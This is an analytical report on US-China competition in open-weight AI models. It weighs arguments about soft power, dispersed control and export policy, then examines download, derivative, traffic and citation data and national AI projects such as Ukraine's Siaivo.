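CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (March 2026) recommends that Washington do more for American open models, adjust its export controls and give companies a reason to use permissive licences. It refers to the influence that China "hopes to gain", which is suitably cautious wording.

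Goodwill and dependence don't always occur together. A government may resent a supplier it cannot leave, or be grateful to a supplier and still switch to a cheaper model.

People also need to know that a company helped them before they can be grateful to it. Someone who uses Inkling, the American model whose training drew partly on Kimi, has no reason to think of Moonshot, Kimi's developer. Lambert makes a related point about Llama and R1, that most applications reach a model through an online interface, and using an open model does not show that their developers chose it for its openness.

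China also tends to offer developing countries other benefits along with its models. Dans notes that President Xi has promised them AI tools, international cooperation centres and thousands of training places. If China became more popular there, it would be hard to say how much the models had contributed. A fair test would compare people who know their model is Chinese with similar people who don't, or look at how governments voted on AI rules before and after they adopted a Chinese model. Goodwill can also disappear quickly. Ng expects that the June shutdown of Anthropic's models reduced goodwill toward the United States.

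### Openness disperses control

The arguments so far depend on which country a model comes from. Civil libertarians and some companies argue instead that openness is democratic in itself. In their view, powerful AI controlled by a few companies or governments endangers everyone else's freedom, while open weights let many people run, inspect and change a model. This reasoning implies that Chinese open releases are good for democracy too, though American companies seldom say so.

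Stanley comes closest to accepting this. He asks whether language models will turn out like nuclear power, which suits central control, or like solar power, which anyone can put on a roof. He argues that open research spreads expertise, which makes it less likely that one company or nation will dominate, and that outsiders who can examine a model have a better chance of finding its biases. He credits DeepSeek with greatly helping open research and thinks the usual description of an arms race between two countries leaves out what researchers are doing.

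Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in an essay in 2024 and again in August 2026. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls it "inherently problematic" to think that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also wants American open models to be the best in the world, which is a different aim from dispersing control. Meta has not been consistent about openness. After the Llama releases, it began to mix open models with closed ones, and in August 2026 it said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

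Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July signed by more than 200 companies and organisations, adds an argument about security. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure, and outsiders may not notice when one goes wrong. Many teams working on open models can find and fix more flaws. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that he agreed with much of the letter but not with its assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He is especially worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute even in the best case. The letter does not address this problem, since its examples of defence come from software, where a defender can sometimes ship a repair the same day.

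Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which wants to pause the development of advanced AI, rejects the choice between control of AI by a few and control by many. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he asks what makes Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable".

Another problem is that open weights give control to governments as well as citizens. Grogan recommends them to states because no vendor can interfere with what a state does with its copy. That makes them just as useful to a secret police force whose requests an American company would refuse. Just Security's 2024 essay describes how Western optimists once expected the internet to weaken authoritarian rule. President Clinton said in 1997 that greater openness would make it harder for China's government to stand in the way. The Chinese government regulated the internet heavily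 and ended up more firmly in control.

The argument would be stronger if open models had led to more independent developers and hosts, or if journalists in a repressive country had kept using an open model after their government blocked the closed services. It would be weaker if the police there used open models more than the journalists did.

### Publication gives rivals what they could not build

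In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, including some affiliated with the Chinese army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for the ENFORCE Act to "keep American AI out of China's hands". The bill could have stopped American developers from releasing open weights. McCaul's argument assumes that China could not build an equally good model and that withholding the American one would deny China the capability. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) replied that policymakers should ask whose open models they want the world to rely on. The success of R1 and Kimi K3 has since weakened McCaul's argument more directly, because China's army can now use better open models from its own country.

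Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes closed models, does not defend McCaul's argument. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that both companies were warning Washington about the risks of powerful open models, but Amodei's statement a few days later rejected a ban. His greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. He writes that whether they publish those models is "irrelevant". The most dangerous one might be a model that a Chinese laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the army and the security ministry.

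Amodei would rather keep advanced chips out of China and stop the large-scale distillation of American models. He thinks China cannot overtake the United States without American chips, but can get within a few months of it through distillation. The open letter defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique, though it accepts that unlawful copying from closed models is a problem. Axios notes that some advocates of open models fear a crackdown would also affect models built without distillation.

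Amodei's premises support the strongest case against an American release, although he does not make it himself. If China is short of chips, and if distillation (copying a model's answers through a paid interface) already brings it within months of the lead, then publishing the weights of the best American model would close the rest of the gap at once. This argument applies only to models well ahead of anything China has, so it gives no reason to withhold Ergo or gpt-oss. It also gives little reason to keep ordinary models closed, because distillation works on closed models too.

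The R Street Institute doubts that withholding even the best model keeps its capability scarce. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, which was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to a small group of defenders. Within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code by running several older open models in parallel. The comparison somewhat overstates the older models' ability, since searching code where Mythos has already found flaws is easier than searching code nobody has examined. R Street takes the episode as proof that restrictions fail, but it fits McCaul's worry equally well, because the models Aisle used to get around the restriction were earlier American open releases.

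The fear of arming rivals would be justified if a hostile army had used an American open model for something its own country's models could not do. Chinese researchers have used Llama, but that alone does not show that this has happened.

### Do the two sides stand for democracy and autocracy?

These arguments focus on countries and leave out companies. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West have argued that "open" AI can entrench large firms instead of weakening them. The list of signatories to the open letter partly supports this view. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, and Nvidia sells the chips. Users of a free model still have to pay somebody to run it. Nolan notes that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry even while rivals earned more from closed models.

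The other side has commercial interests too. According to Axios, critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei denies wanting this. OpenAI has taken both positions. Within days of the report that it was warning Washington about open models, it had signed the letter defending them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A company's argument may be right even when it serves the company's interests, but those interests are a reason to look for independent evidence.

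The labels fit badly in other ways. The R Street Institute points out that openness is an engineering and distribution choice that isn't inherently Chinese, and that closed models aren't inherently democratic. Gardels calls it a paradox that a closed society publishes its models while the most open society mostly keeps its own private. Falcon, a well-known family of open models, fits neither side of the usual division because it comes from the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy friendly to the United States.

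Critics are particularly suspicious of the phrase "democratic AI". The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* objects that OpenAI sells "democratic AI" through billion-dollar partnerships with authoritarian governments. Hendrix (2025), in Tech Policy Press, asks whether working closely with the US government is a good way to advance democratic AI when democracy in the United States is itself faltering. Discussing Anthropic's position on China, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that worrying about capability in "the wrong state's hands" may be sound American policy but is "not a safety argument".

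These objections show that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it helps democracy, but the two countries still differ. China's government requires its developers to censor answers about Tiananmen, and the US government has no equivalent rule. In June, however, the US government cut off foreign users. Someone worried about slanted answers has more reason to avoid a Chinese model, while someone worried about suddenly losing access may prefer a model they can download.

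Democracies also have different interests. Dans hopes that Chinese competition will break up the American oligopoly and lower prices for Europe, India, Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, provided they do not swap one dependence for another. If he is right, the same Chinese release could strengthen India and weaken the United States, and anyone adding up the gains for "the democracies" would have to decide how much weight to give each country.

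## Whose open models are used, and where: downloads, derivatives and traffic

The arguments about values, dependence and goodwill all assume that many people outside China use Chinese models. Nobody can check this directly, because developers don't receive usage data from open-weight models. Researchers instead rely on downloads, derivative models, requests through intermediary services, scientific papers and estimates of who uses which chatbot. Chinese open models have led American ones on most of these measures since the summer of 2025. The size of the lead varies widely between measures, and scientists with no link to China still choose non-Chinese open models more often.

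### 17% or 41% of downloads

Most figures come from Hugging Face's model-sharing site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. It leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads and counts each user at most once a day. It also excludes downloads of any model more than a year old, because old software keeps loading outdated models that hardly anyone uses. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly download a small model called OPT-125M.

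Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese organisations received 17.1% of downloads and those from American organisations 15.8%. China's lead was new, since the United States led by 27.5% to 6.3% over the whole period from 2020. But 57.6% of downloads in the final year went to models not attributed to any country, because they came from unaffiliated individuals or from international and online groups. Many of these individuals and groups repackage other developers' work. One online group, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads, more than all American organisations together. If it uploads a compressed copy of a model from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open model family, downloads of that copy count towards the group's share, not China's.

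In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) put Chinese models' share of downloads over the previous year much higher, at 41%. The American share quoted with it is 36.5%. The two periods differ by some months, but most of the discrepancy probably comes from downloads with no country assigned. Excluding these raises China's share in Longpre and colleagues' data to 40% and the American share to 37%, almost the same as the later figures.

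Hugging Face also notes that models without a clear home country account for about half of all downloads on the site. If that still holds, the 41% figure is probably China's share of downloads of models with a clear home country. If it were China's share of all downloads, the United States and the rest of the world would have only about 9% between them.

The models people download have also become less open. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% by 2025. Outsiders therefore cannot look up the training data behind most downloads, whichever country the models come from.

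### Most Chinese downloads are of Qwen, and most of all downloads are of small models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads of only about 1,500 well-known models that produce text. It excludes image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search engines, and assigns each model to the region where its developer has its headquarters. From November 2023 to March 2026, Chinese models were downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. China overtook the United States in late July 2025.

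Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. All other Chinese developers together had about 210 million, less than a third of the American total, so the Chinese lead in downloads comes from Alibaba. Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese open models, contributes little to that lead.

Alibaba leads because it publishes models in many sizes and people mostly download small ones. About three quarters of the downloads in this count were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. In February 2026, six of Alibaba's Qwen models, each with eight billion parameters or fewer, had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than the 32.8 million for all models from six competitors combined, including OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and Moonshot.

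Downloads are distributed differently among larger models. DeepSeek has 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters. Between 100 and 250 billion, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b leads with 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, about six times as many as the next model. Its downloads are far higher than its place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard would suggest.

Small models account for an even larger share of downloads when the count includes every type of model. Hugging Face's August 2026 analysis, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, found that, among models of known size, those with fewer than one billion parameters had received 83% of all downloads in the site's history, while those with more than 100 billion had received 1%. These figures come from an account in the Chinese financial press, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which also reports that 1.5% of the models on the site drew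 99.2% of the downloads.

Many of the smallest models sort, search or label text but don't write answers, so people don't ask them political questions, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square. A count dominated by these models is therefore poor evidence of how far political content has spread, though it may be some evidence of whose tools companies build into their software.

The size of the Chinese lead also depends on how researchers treat machines that download the same file repeatedly. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their older data, which ends in July 2025, but not from the data they have collected since. China led by 23 million downloads at the start of August 2025, so nearly all of its later lead of 428 million comes from unfiltered counts. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that automated tests inflate the numbers, especially for small models, where Qwen is strongest,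 but say that other measures of use show the same trend.

Download totals for the same model family can differ widely between sources. The state-owned *Global Times* reported that Qwen had passed three billion downloads in six months, citing a Hugging Face report (Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, a month with a major Qwen release, and six months at that rate would total less than one billion. Growth might explain part of the difference, but the two counts probably cover different models and treat repeated downloads differently.

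### What people build on

Making a derivative of a model takes more effort than downloading it, so derivatives are better evidence that people are using the model. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Europe's share fell to 4% from a peak of 58%, when Mistral's early models were the usual choice. Qwen alone accounted for 69% in February 2026, compared with 11% for Meta's Llama. Lambert and Brand counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, but some spam still got through and caused a spike in June 2024.

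The number of Qwen derivatives is much less certain than the trend. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, more than Google's and Meta's combined, or over 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" is included. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, gives more than 170,000 by the end of November, but Alibaba's own team had already announced more than 300,000 in August.

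Americans make many of these derivatives. In the first seven months of 2026, most open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published were altered versions of Chinese ones, 华尔街见闻 reports. Some were fine-tuned, and others were compressed or converted to run on particular chips. The American chipmaker AMD published many such conversions but no original model of that size. The same file can count as American or Chinese, depending on whether a researcher credits the uploader or the original developer. Some governments also build national models on foreign weights.

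Crediting derivatives to the original developer can also mislead. Counting Perplexity's modified version of R1 as another success for DeepSeek is fair as a measure of technical reach, but the political effect is the opposite, because Perplexity removed the model's censorship.

### Traffic through intermediaries

Requests are better evidence of use than downloads, because a downloaded model may never be run. The best-known public data on requests come from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to models from many companies. It measures use in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Lambert and Brand found that among the ten most-used open models each month, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

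In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place.

Lambert and Brand's data also show how quickly customers leave a developer. Meta had 37.4% of open-model tokens in January 2025 and none by August, although Llama was still second in total downloads in March 2026. DeepSeek peaked at 75.6% in June 2025 and fell to 31.1% by January 2026, when Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model released the month before. These shifts are evidence against strong dependence on any single developer, but weaker evidence against dependence on China, since most of the customers who left DeepSeek seem to have gone to other Chinese models.

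OpenRouter's customers are unusual, however. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because it covers a limited range of models and users and over-represents models that are hard to reach elsewhere. A company that wants only GPT can buy it directly from OpenAI and never appear in OpenRouter's statistics. On Vercel, a platform that hosts web applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. That share is large, but far smaller than OpenRouter's top ten suggests.

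Surveys suggest that more people try open models than rely on them. In a 2026 survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models were used in finished products or services 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributes this to poor deployment tools, not model quality.

### Which models scientists choose

Download figures are grouped by the developer's country and usually don't show the user's. Scientific papers list their authors' institutions, so they can show whether researchers outside China are choosing Chinese models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles and found about 157,000, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose authors had used a language model in their research. The software used to distinguish actual use from passing mentions was right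 about 89% of the time in tests.

Many of these papers compare several models, so including Qwen doesn't mean the authors prefer it. Dunivin therefore focused on papers that use a single model family. The share of those papers using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight models reached 44.0%, and half of that was Qwen. Llama peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and fell to 8.6%.

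Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 24.8% of the papers in the 2026 sample but accounted for 44.0% of the increase in open-weight use since 2023. Their odds of choosing an open-weight model were 2.23 times those of other researchers. The next table gives Dunivin's estimates for 2026, adjusted for other differences between the papers.

| Authors | Used a Chinese open-weight model | Used another open-weight model |
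|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No visible link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Outside China, scientists who choose a single open model pick a non-Chinese one about twice as often as a Chinese one. This is the best evidence that the global totals exaggerate how widely foreigners have adopted Chinese models. Its main weakness is delay, since a paper published in early 2026 may describe experiments from a year earlier. The evidence therefore does not cover Kimi K3 or its successor.

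Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, concluded instead that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at similar rates. But they searched only titles and abstracts, and counted any mention of a model. Dunivin's count is a better indication of which models researchers choose to use because it covers the full text and is designed to exclude papers that merely discuss a model.

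Jin and colleagues also searched American patents and found many references to Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost none to Qwen or DeepSeek. They suspect that companies use Chinese models but avoid admitting it in legal documents. That is possible, but the companies may simply not use these models. Many patent applications that mention recent Chinese models may also not have appeared yet, because American applications usually become public only 18 months after filing.

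### Where people use DeepSeek

The most detailed country figures on AI use by the general public come from Microsoft. It estimates how many people use AI from data that its products send back, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices (Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026)). For the second half of 2025, it estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and about 43% in Russia (ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026)). Ground News' *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* gives 23% to 25% for Syria and Iran. DeepSeek's share was low in North America and Europe.

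Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed all six of those countries as "Not Free" in its 2025 ratings. It gave the same rating to Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Uganda, where DeepSeek also did well according to Euronews (2026). Use may therefore be related to the type of government, but their shared rating cannot explain why DeepSeek's share is more than twice as high in Belarus as in Iran.

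Blocked access explains the highest shares better. DeepSeek has less competition in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services are restricted or people have limited access to foreign technology. Authoritarian government and blocked access tend to go together, partly because Washington sanctions many of its authoritarian opponents. People in Minsk may use DeepSeek because they cannot easily get ChatGPT, whatever they think of the Chinese government. Access isn't the whole explanation either, since Iran and Syria have also faced heavy American sanctions and have much lower shares.

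In Africa, price and distribution probably matter more. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) also credits promotion and partnerships with companies such as Huawei for its use there. ClickOrlando notes that in many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was also the default chatbot on Chinese phones. Some rich democracies, including Australia, Germany and the United States, have tried to limit its use over security concerns, which would lower its share there even if users cared only about price and quality.

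To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare poor democracies with poor autocracies where the same American services are available at the same price. If DeepSeek were much more popular in the autocracies, type of government would look like a separate cause. The published shares for sanctioned countries are not enough to settle this.

DeepSeek also has few users in some countries where its share is high. It has about half the market in Belarus and Cuba, but both had low use of AI overall. Microsoft's estimates are also uncertain, and the company sells competing products. Bright Simons, of the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, said there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa (*Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*). But he thought cost pushed Africans towards open models, whether Llama or Chinese ones.

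These figures also seem to reflect mainly the use of DeepSeek's own chatbot rather than its open weights. Chatbot users depend on DeepSeek's servers, as they would with a closed model. A bank in Nairobi that runs R1 on its own machines does not depend on those servers, but its use would probably not appear in Microsoft's data.

### Do American restrictions push developers towards open models?

American restrictions may lead developers to turn to open models, just as blocked access may send ordinary users to DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues looked for this effect on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, by counting forks, or personal copies of a software project. They compared the five weeks before and after each of four American decisions. These were the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

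Jin and colleagues found that forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers they associate with China, and by 0.012 among those they associate with the United States. The Chinese increase amounts to one extra fork per project every seven weeks. They also compared these projects with other software, to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub. The difference was largest around the export controls that most directly limited access to chips, as one would expect if the restrictions were the cause.

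But the study infers where developers were only from the time of day. It classes a fork as Chinese if it happened at or before hour 17, and as American if it happened later. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is the time in London in winter. If the study uses those times, its "Chinese" hours include the whole working day in Berlin and Bangalore and the morning in New York. A surge of interest among European or Indian developers would then look like a Chinese reaction to American policy.

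Other events could also have caused the surge. DeepSeek published its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's export controls. Chinese developers would have wanted to copy and try V3 with or without new controls. Comparing AI projects with other software does not separate the two effects, because a new language model draws people to AI projects in particular.

Jin and colleagues write that the restrictions are "associated with" greater interest in open models, but their evidence does not show that the restrictions caused it. The evidence also covers open projects from any country, including Llama, so even a proven effect would not show that restrictions make developers prefer Chinese models.

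The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's newest models could provide a cleaner test, because it was sudden and worldwide. Use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% that month, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which draws on Mozilla's figures. But the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 at about the same time, and use of popular new models often grows quickly anyway. A convincing study would have to follow Anthropic's customers before, during and after the 18-day shutdown to see who switched, to which models, and whether they came back.

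### What the counts miss

Download counts overstate use when downloads are automated and understate it when many people use a private copy. A test that fetches a model every night for a year adds 365 downloads, even under Longpre and colleagues' rule of counting one per user per day, while a company that downloads the model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud providers also keep their own copies, and that many people download from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The missing users could be anywhere, so nobody knows whether a complete count would widen or narrow the Chinese lead.

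The Open Source Initiative reports that open models account for 20% of tokens but only 4% of revenue. Users benefit from the low prices, but developers have less to spend on their next model. A country could lead in downloads while its rival's closed models earned most of the money for new data centres.

Interest in a model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. A cumulative download total never falls, so it still includes downloads by people who stopped using the model long ago.

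Influence is even harder to infer from these numbers. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, use their download records to argue that the leading open models will shape global norms and determine "which cultural assumptions are encoded". They may be right, but the records show only which files people downloaded. A company that downloads Qwen to sort invoices counts the same as a newspaper that uses it to write about Taiwan.

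## What governments build on open models, and whom they come to depend on

National AI projects are better evidence than download records because governments announce them, usually name their partners and sometimes explain their choice of model. Most of the foreign models that governments are known to have built on are American, and so are most of the chips and cloud services used with them. Chinese models are becoming more common, but there is little evidence so far that a free Chinese model has led a government to buy Chinese technology.

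### Which models governments choose

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of AI projects that governments outside the United States and China have backed with public money. By June 2026, its *The Rise of Sovereign AI* listed 185 projects, about 63 of which build or adapt a model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez 2026) gives the fullest breakdown of the models these projects started from, using data through January. Twenty-three projects had named an existing base model, and some used more than one, for a total of 36 choices.

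| Base model | Developer | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, US | 14 | 39% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 | 19% |
| Gemma | Google, US | 6 | 17% |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 | 14% |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | OpenAI, US | 3 | 8% |
| Other | | 1 | 3% |

This order is very different from the one on Hugging Face, where most new derivatives use Qwen. The difference is probably partly because the index goes back to 2023, when Llama was the obvious choice, and ministries change models less readily than hobbyists do.

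Newer projects seem to rely less on American models. Four projects built on Qwen were added in 2025, one each quarter. Two are in Thailand, one is in the United Arab Emirates and one is in Uganda. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) adds Egypt. It also describes a closer tie in Kazakhstan, where the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical help with the national model, AlemLLM, reportedly on a base that 01.AI has not published. Kazakhstan, which isn't using open weights, may depend on its supplier more than any of the Qwen users do.

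The count has large gaps. Only 25 of the 63 model projects had named a base model by June. The rest trained a model from scratch or did not disclose their base, and a government on good terms with Washington might prefer not to mention a Chinese one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) notes that governments disclose the model services they buy less often than the models they build. So the index probably understates how much governments rely on closed models.

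### Ukraine's national model

In June 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation signed an agreement with the telephone company Kyivstar to create a Ukrainian language model, which the public later named Siaivo ("radiance") in a vote on the government's app, Diia. According to Ekonomichna Pravda's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком*, Kyivstar builds and pays for the model, while the ministry coordinates the experts, prepares the data and draws up ethical rules. Kyivstar will hand the finished model to the state, which had spent no public money on it when Digital State published *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*.

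The partners never planned to train a model from scratch. The ministry compared several open models, including Mistral's and OpenAI's gpt-oss, before choosing Google's Gemma, its chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, told Marchandon and Lo Nostro (2026) in *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*. Gemma and Mistral had matched closed models on many tests. The Odessa Journal lists more reasons for choosing Gemma: it can take in 128,000 tokens at once, it comes in several sizes, and two Ukrainian models, Lapa and MamayLM, already used it.

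None of these reasons is political. Kyslyi called the model "essentially a commodity" and said its country of origin was not decisive, as long as Ukraine could run it on its own machines. But both alternatives he named came from friendly countries, so his statement doesn't show how Ukraine would treat a Chinese model that had won the comparison.

Much of the work has gone into data. According to InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026), the team is collecting texts from about 90 institutions, and the state archives alone have supplied more than ten terabytes, some of which still has to be scanned from paper. The developers are also adapting Gemma's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, so that the model processes Ukrainian quickly and correctly. More than 70 specialists will judge the results. The ministry wants to use Siaivo in Diia, a school app and tools for analysing legislation.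 It also plans to publish the basic version and the Ukrainian datasets.

The schedule has slipped by more than a year. Ukraine first planned to launch Siaivo by December 2025, then in late spring 2026, and public access is now due in January 2027. In June 2026 the team was still finishing a four-billion-parameter trial model, which it needed for practice before paying for a bigger training run. In November the developers were still looking for volunteers to check machine-read documents against the original scans, according to InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026). Siaivo is based on Gemma 3, which Google released in March 2025, so the base will be almost two years old when the public gets access.

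Google cannot take Gemma back, but Total Telecom's *Kyivstar, Google to build sovereign Ukrainian LLM* reports that Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, provides the computing power for large-scale training. The model then moves to Ukrainian servers, and Kyivstar plans to build more computing capacity inside the country. *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar* (Lo Nostro and Marchandon, 2026) connects these plans with wartime efforts to protect critical infrastructure.

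Diia's AI assistant runs on Gemini, Google's closed model, and Google provides the tokens for free. The ministry removes personal data before sending anything to Gemini, and Kyslyi describes the arrangement as "interim".

Ukraine's economy ministry also uses Gemma, to help process licences. In Google DeepMind's *The Ministry of Economy, Ecology and Agriculture of Ukraine digitizes licensing process*, the developers say that Gemma was more accurate and consistent than the other open models they tested, and small enough to run on the ministry's own computers. Google chose which customer story to publish, but the ministry's reasons for using Gemma are much like Kyslyi's. Google has become the main supplier of AI models to the Ukrainian state while charging it very little. Siaivo should end Diia's dependence on Gemini, but the state will still rely on a Google base model.

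### Singapore, the Emirates, Poland and Chile

AI Singapore, a national programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Llama and later adopted Qwen. The index dates SEA-LION from its launch in 2023, so it lists Singapore as the first Qwen user, although the switch from Llama came later. Qwen's support for 119 languages is a plausible reason for the switch.

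AI Singapore's change of base model was only a limited shift in allegiance. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that Southeast Asia's leading models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases so that their makers depend on neither country. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) reports that AI Singapore also has one of the largest collections of text in Southeast Asian languages. No supplier can withhold that text, and AI Singapore can use it to train whichever base it picks next.

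In the Emirates, a state university and the technology group G42 released a reasoning model called K2-Think in September 2025. They built it on China's Qwen 2.5, months after the Emirates and American companies had announced a huge data-centre project, Stargate UAE. The government of Abu Dhabi also has a $3.54 billion cloud run by the American company Oracle, with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Emirates got the base model free from China but bought the expensive parts from the United States, which gives Washington far more leverage over the arrangement than Beijing has.

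Poland built its national model, PLLuM, wholly or partly on Mistral's models and announced it in February 2025. Denmark and Bulgaria have also used Mistral's models. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can directly order a French supplier to stop publishing models, which is an advantage for EU members, although Mistral trains on American chips. But Chavez found no new national project built on Mistral's models in the rest of 2025. More of the new European projects, including Switzerland's Apertus and Spain's ALIA, trained their own models instead.

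Chile's Latam-GPT uses Meta's Llama, and its makers have had reason to wonder whether Meta would release an open successor. In spring 2026 Meta's head of AI said its new model, Muse Spark, was not suitable for open release in its current form. Meta had rated the model's chemical and biological abilities as high-risk in internal tests before adding safeguards. By August Meta was planning to publish a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. Chile could keep using Llama during those months, but it had no say in Meta's decision.

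A government's choice of base model can also determine the terms on which it releases its own model. Of the 50 national model projects in the January data, 43 had published their weights or promised to. Projects that adapt an existing model generally keep its licence, so a condition that Meta wrote for Llama may also bind a company in Santiago that uses Latam-GPT. This is one way release norms spread between countries without a treaty or a law.

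### The comparison with Huawei

Sharma argues that China is repeating with AI models what it did with telephone networks. Over two decades, Chinese state credit let poorer countries buy Huawei equipment on terms no ordinary company could match. Huawei became the world's largest supplier and gained a leading position in 5G patents and more influence over technical standards. Nobody has publicly confirmed that China spied through a back door in Huawei's equipment. Sharma thinks China's power came from other countries' dependence on the equipment, because replacing a network is so expensive. The United States first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from its rural networks, and the approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion.

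Sharma's main example of a buyer is Ethiopia. In 2006 it accepted $1.5 billion from ZTE, Huawei's state-controlled competitor, to build a national network. The deal did not require Ethiopia to open its economy, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded huge contracts without competition and would be repaying the money for over a decade. To regain some bargaining power, it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei, so both suppliers were Chinese.

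In the AI version of this strategy, the supplier gives the model away and earns money from related products and services. Alibaba gives away Qwen and sells cloud services. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and Moonshot's income from paid access has reportedly tripled since the model's release. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. The Tony Blair Institute reports that Huawei has also marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips.

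These are mostly examples of what Chinese companies offer. They don't show that any government bought the rest because it had first taken the free model. Egypt has a Qwen project and a Huawei cloud region, but there is no sign that one led to the other, and Qwen belongs to Alibaba, which competes with Huawei in cloud services.

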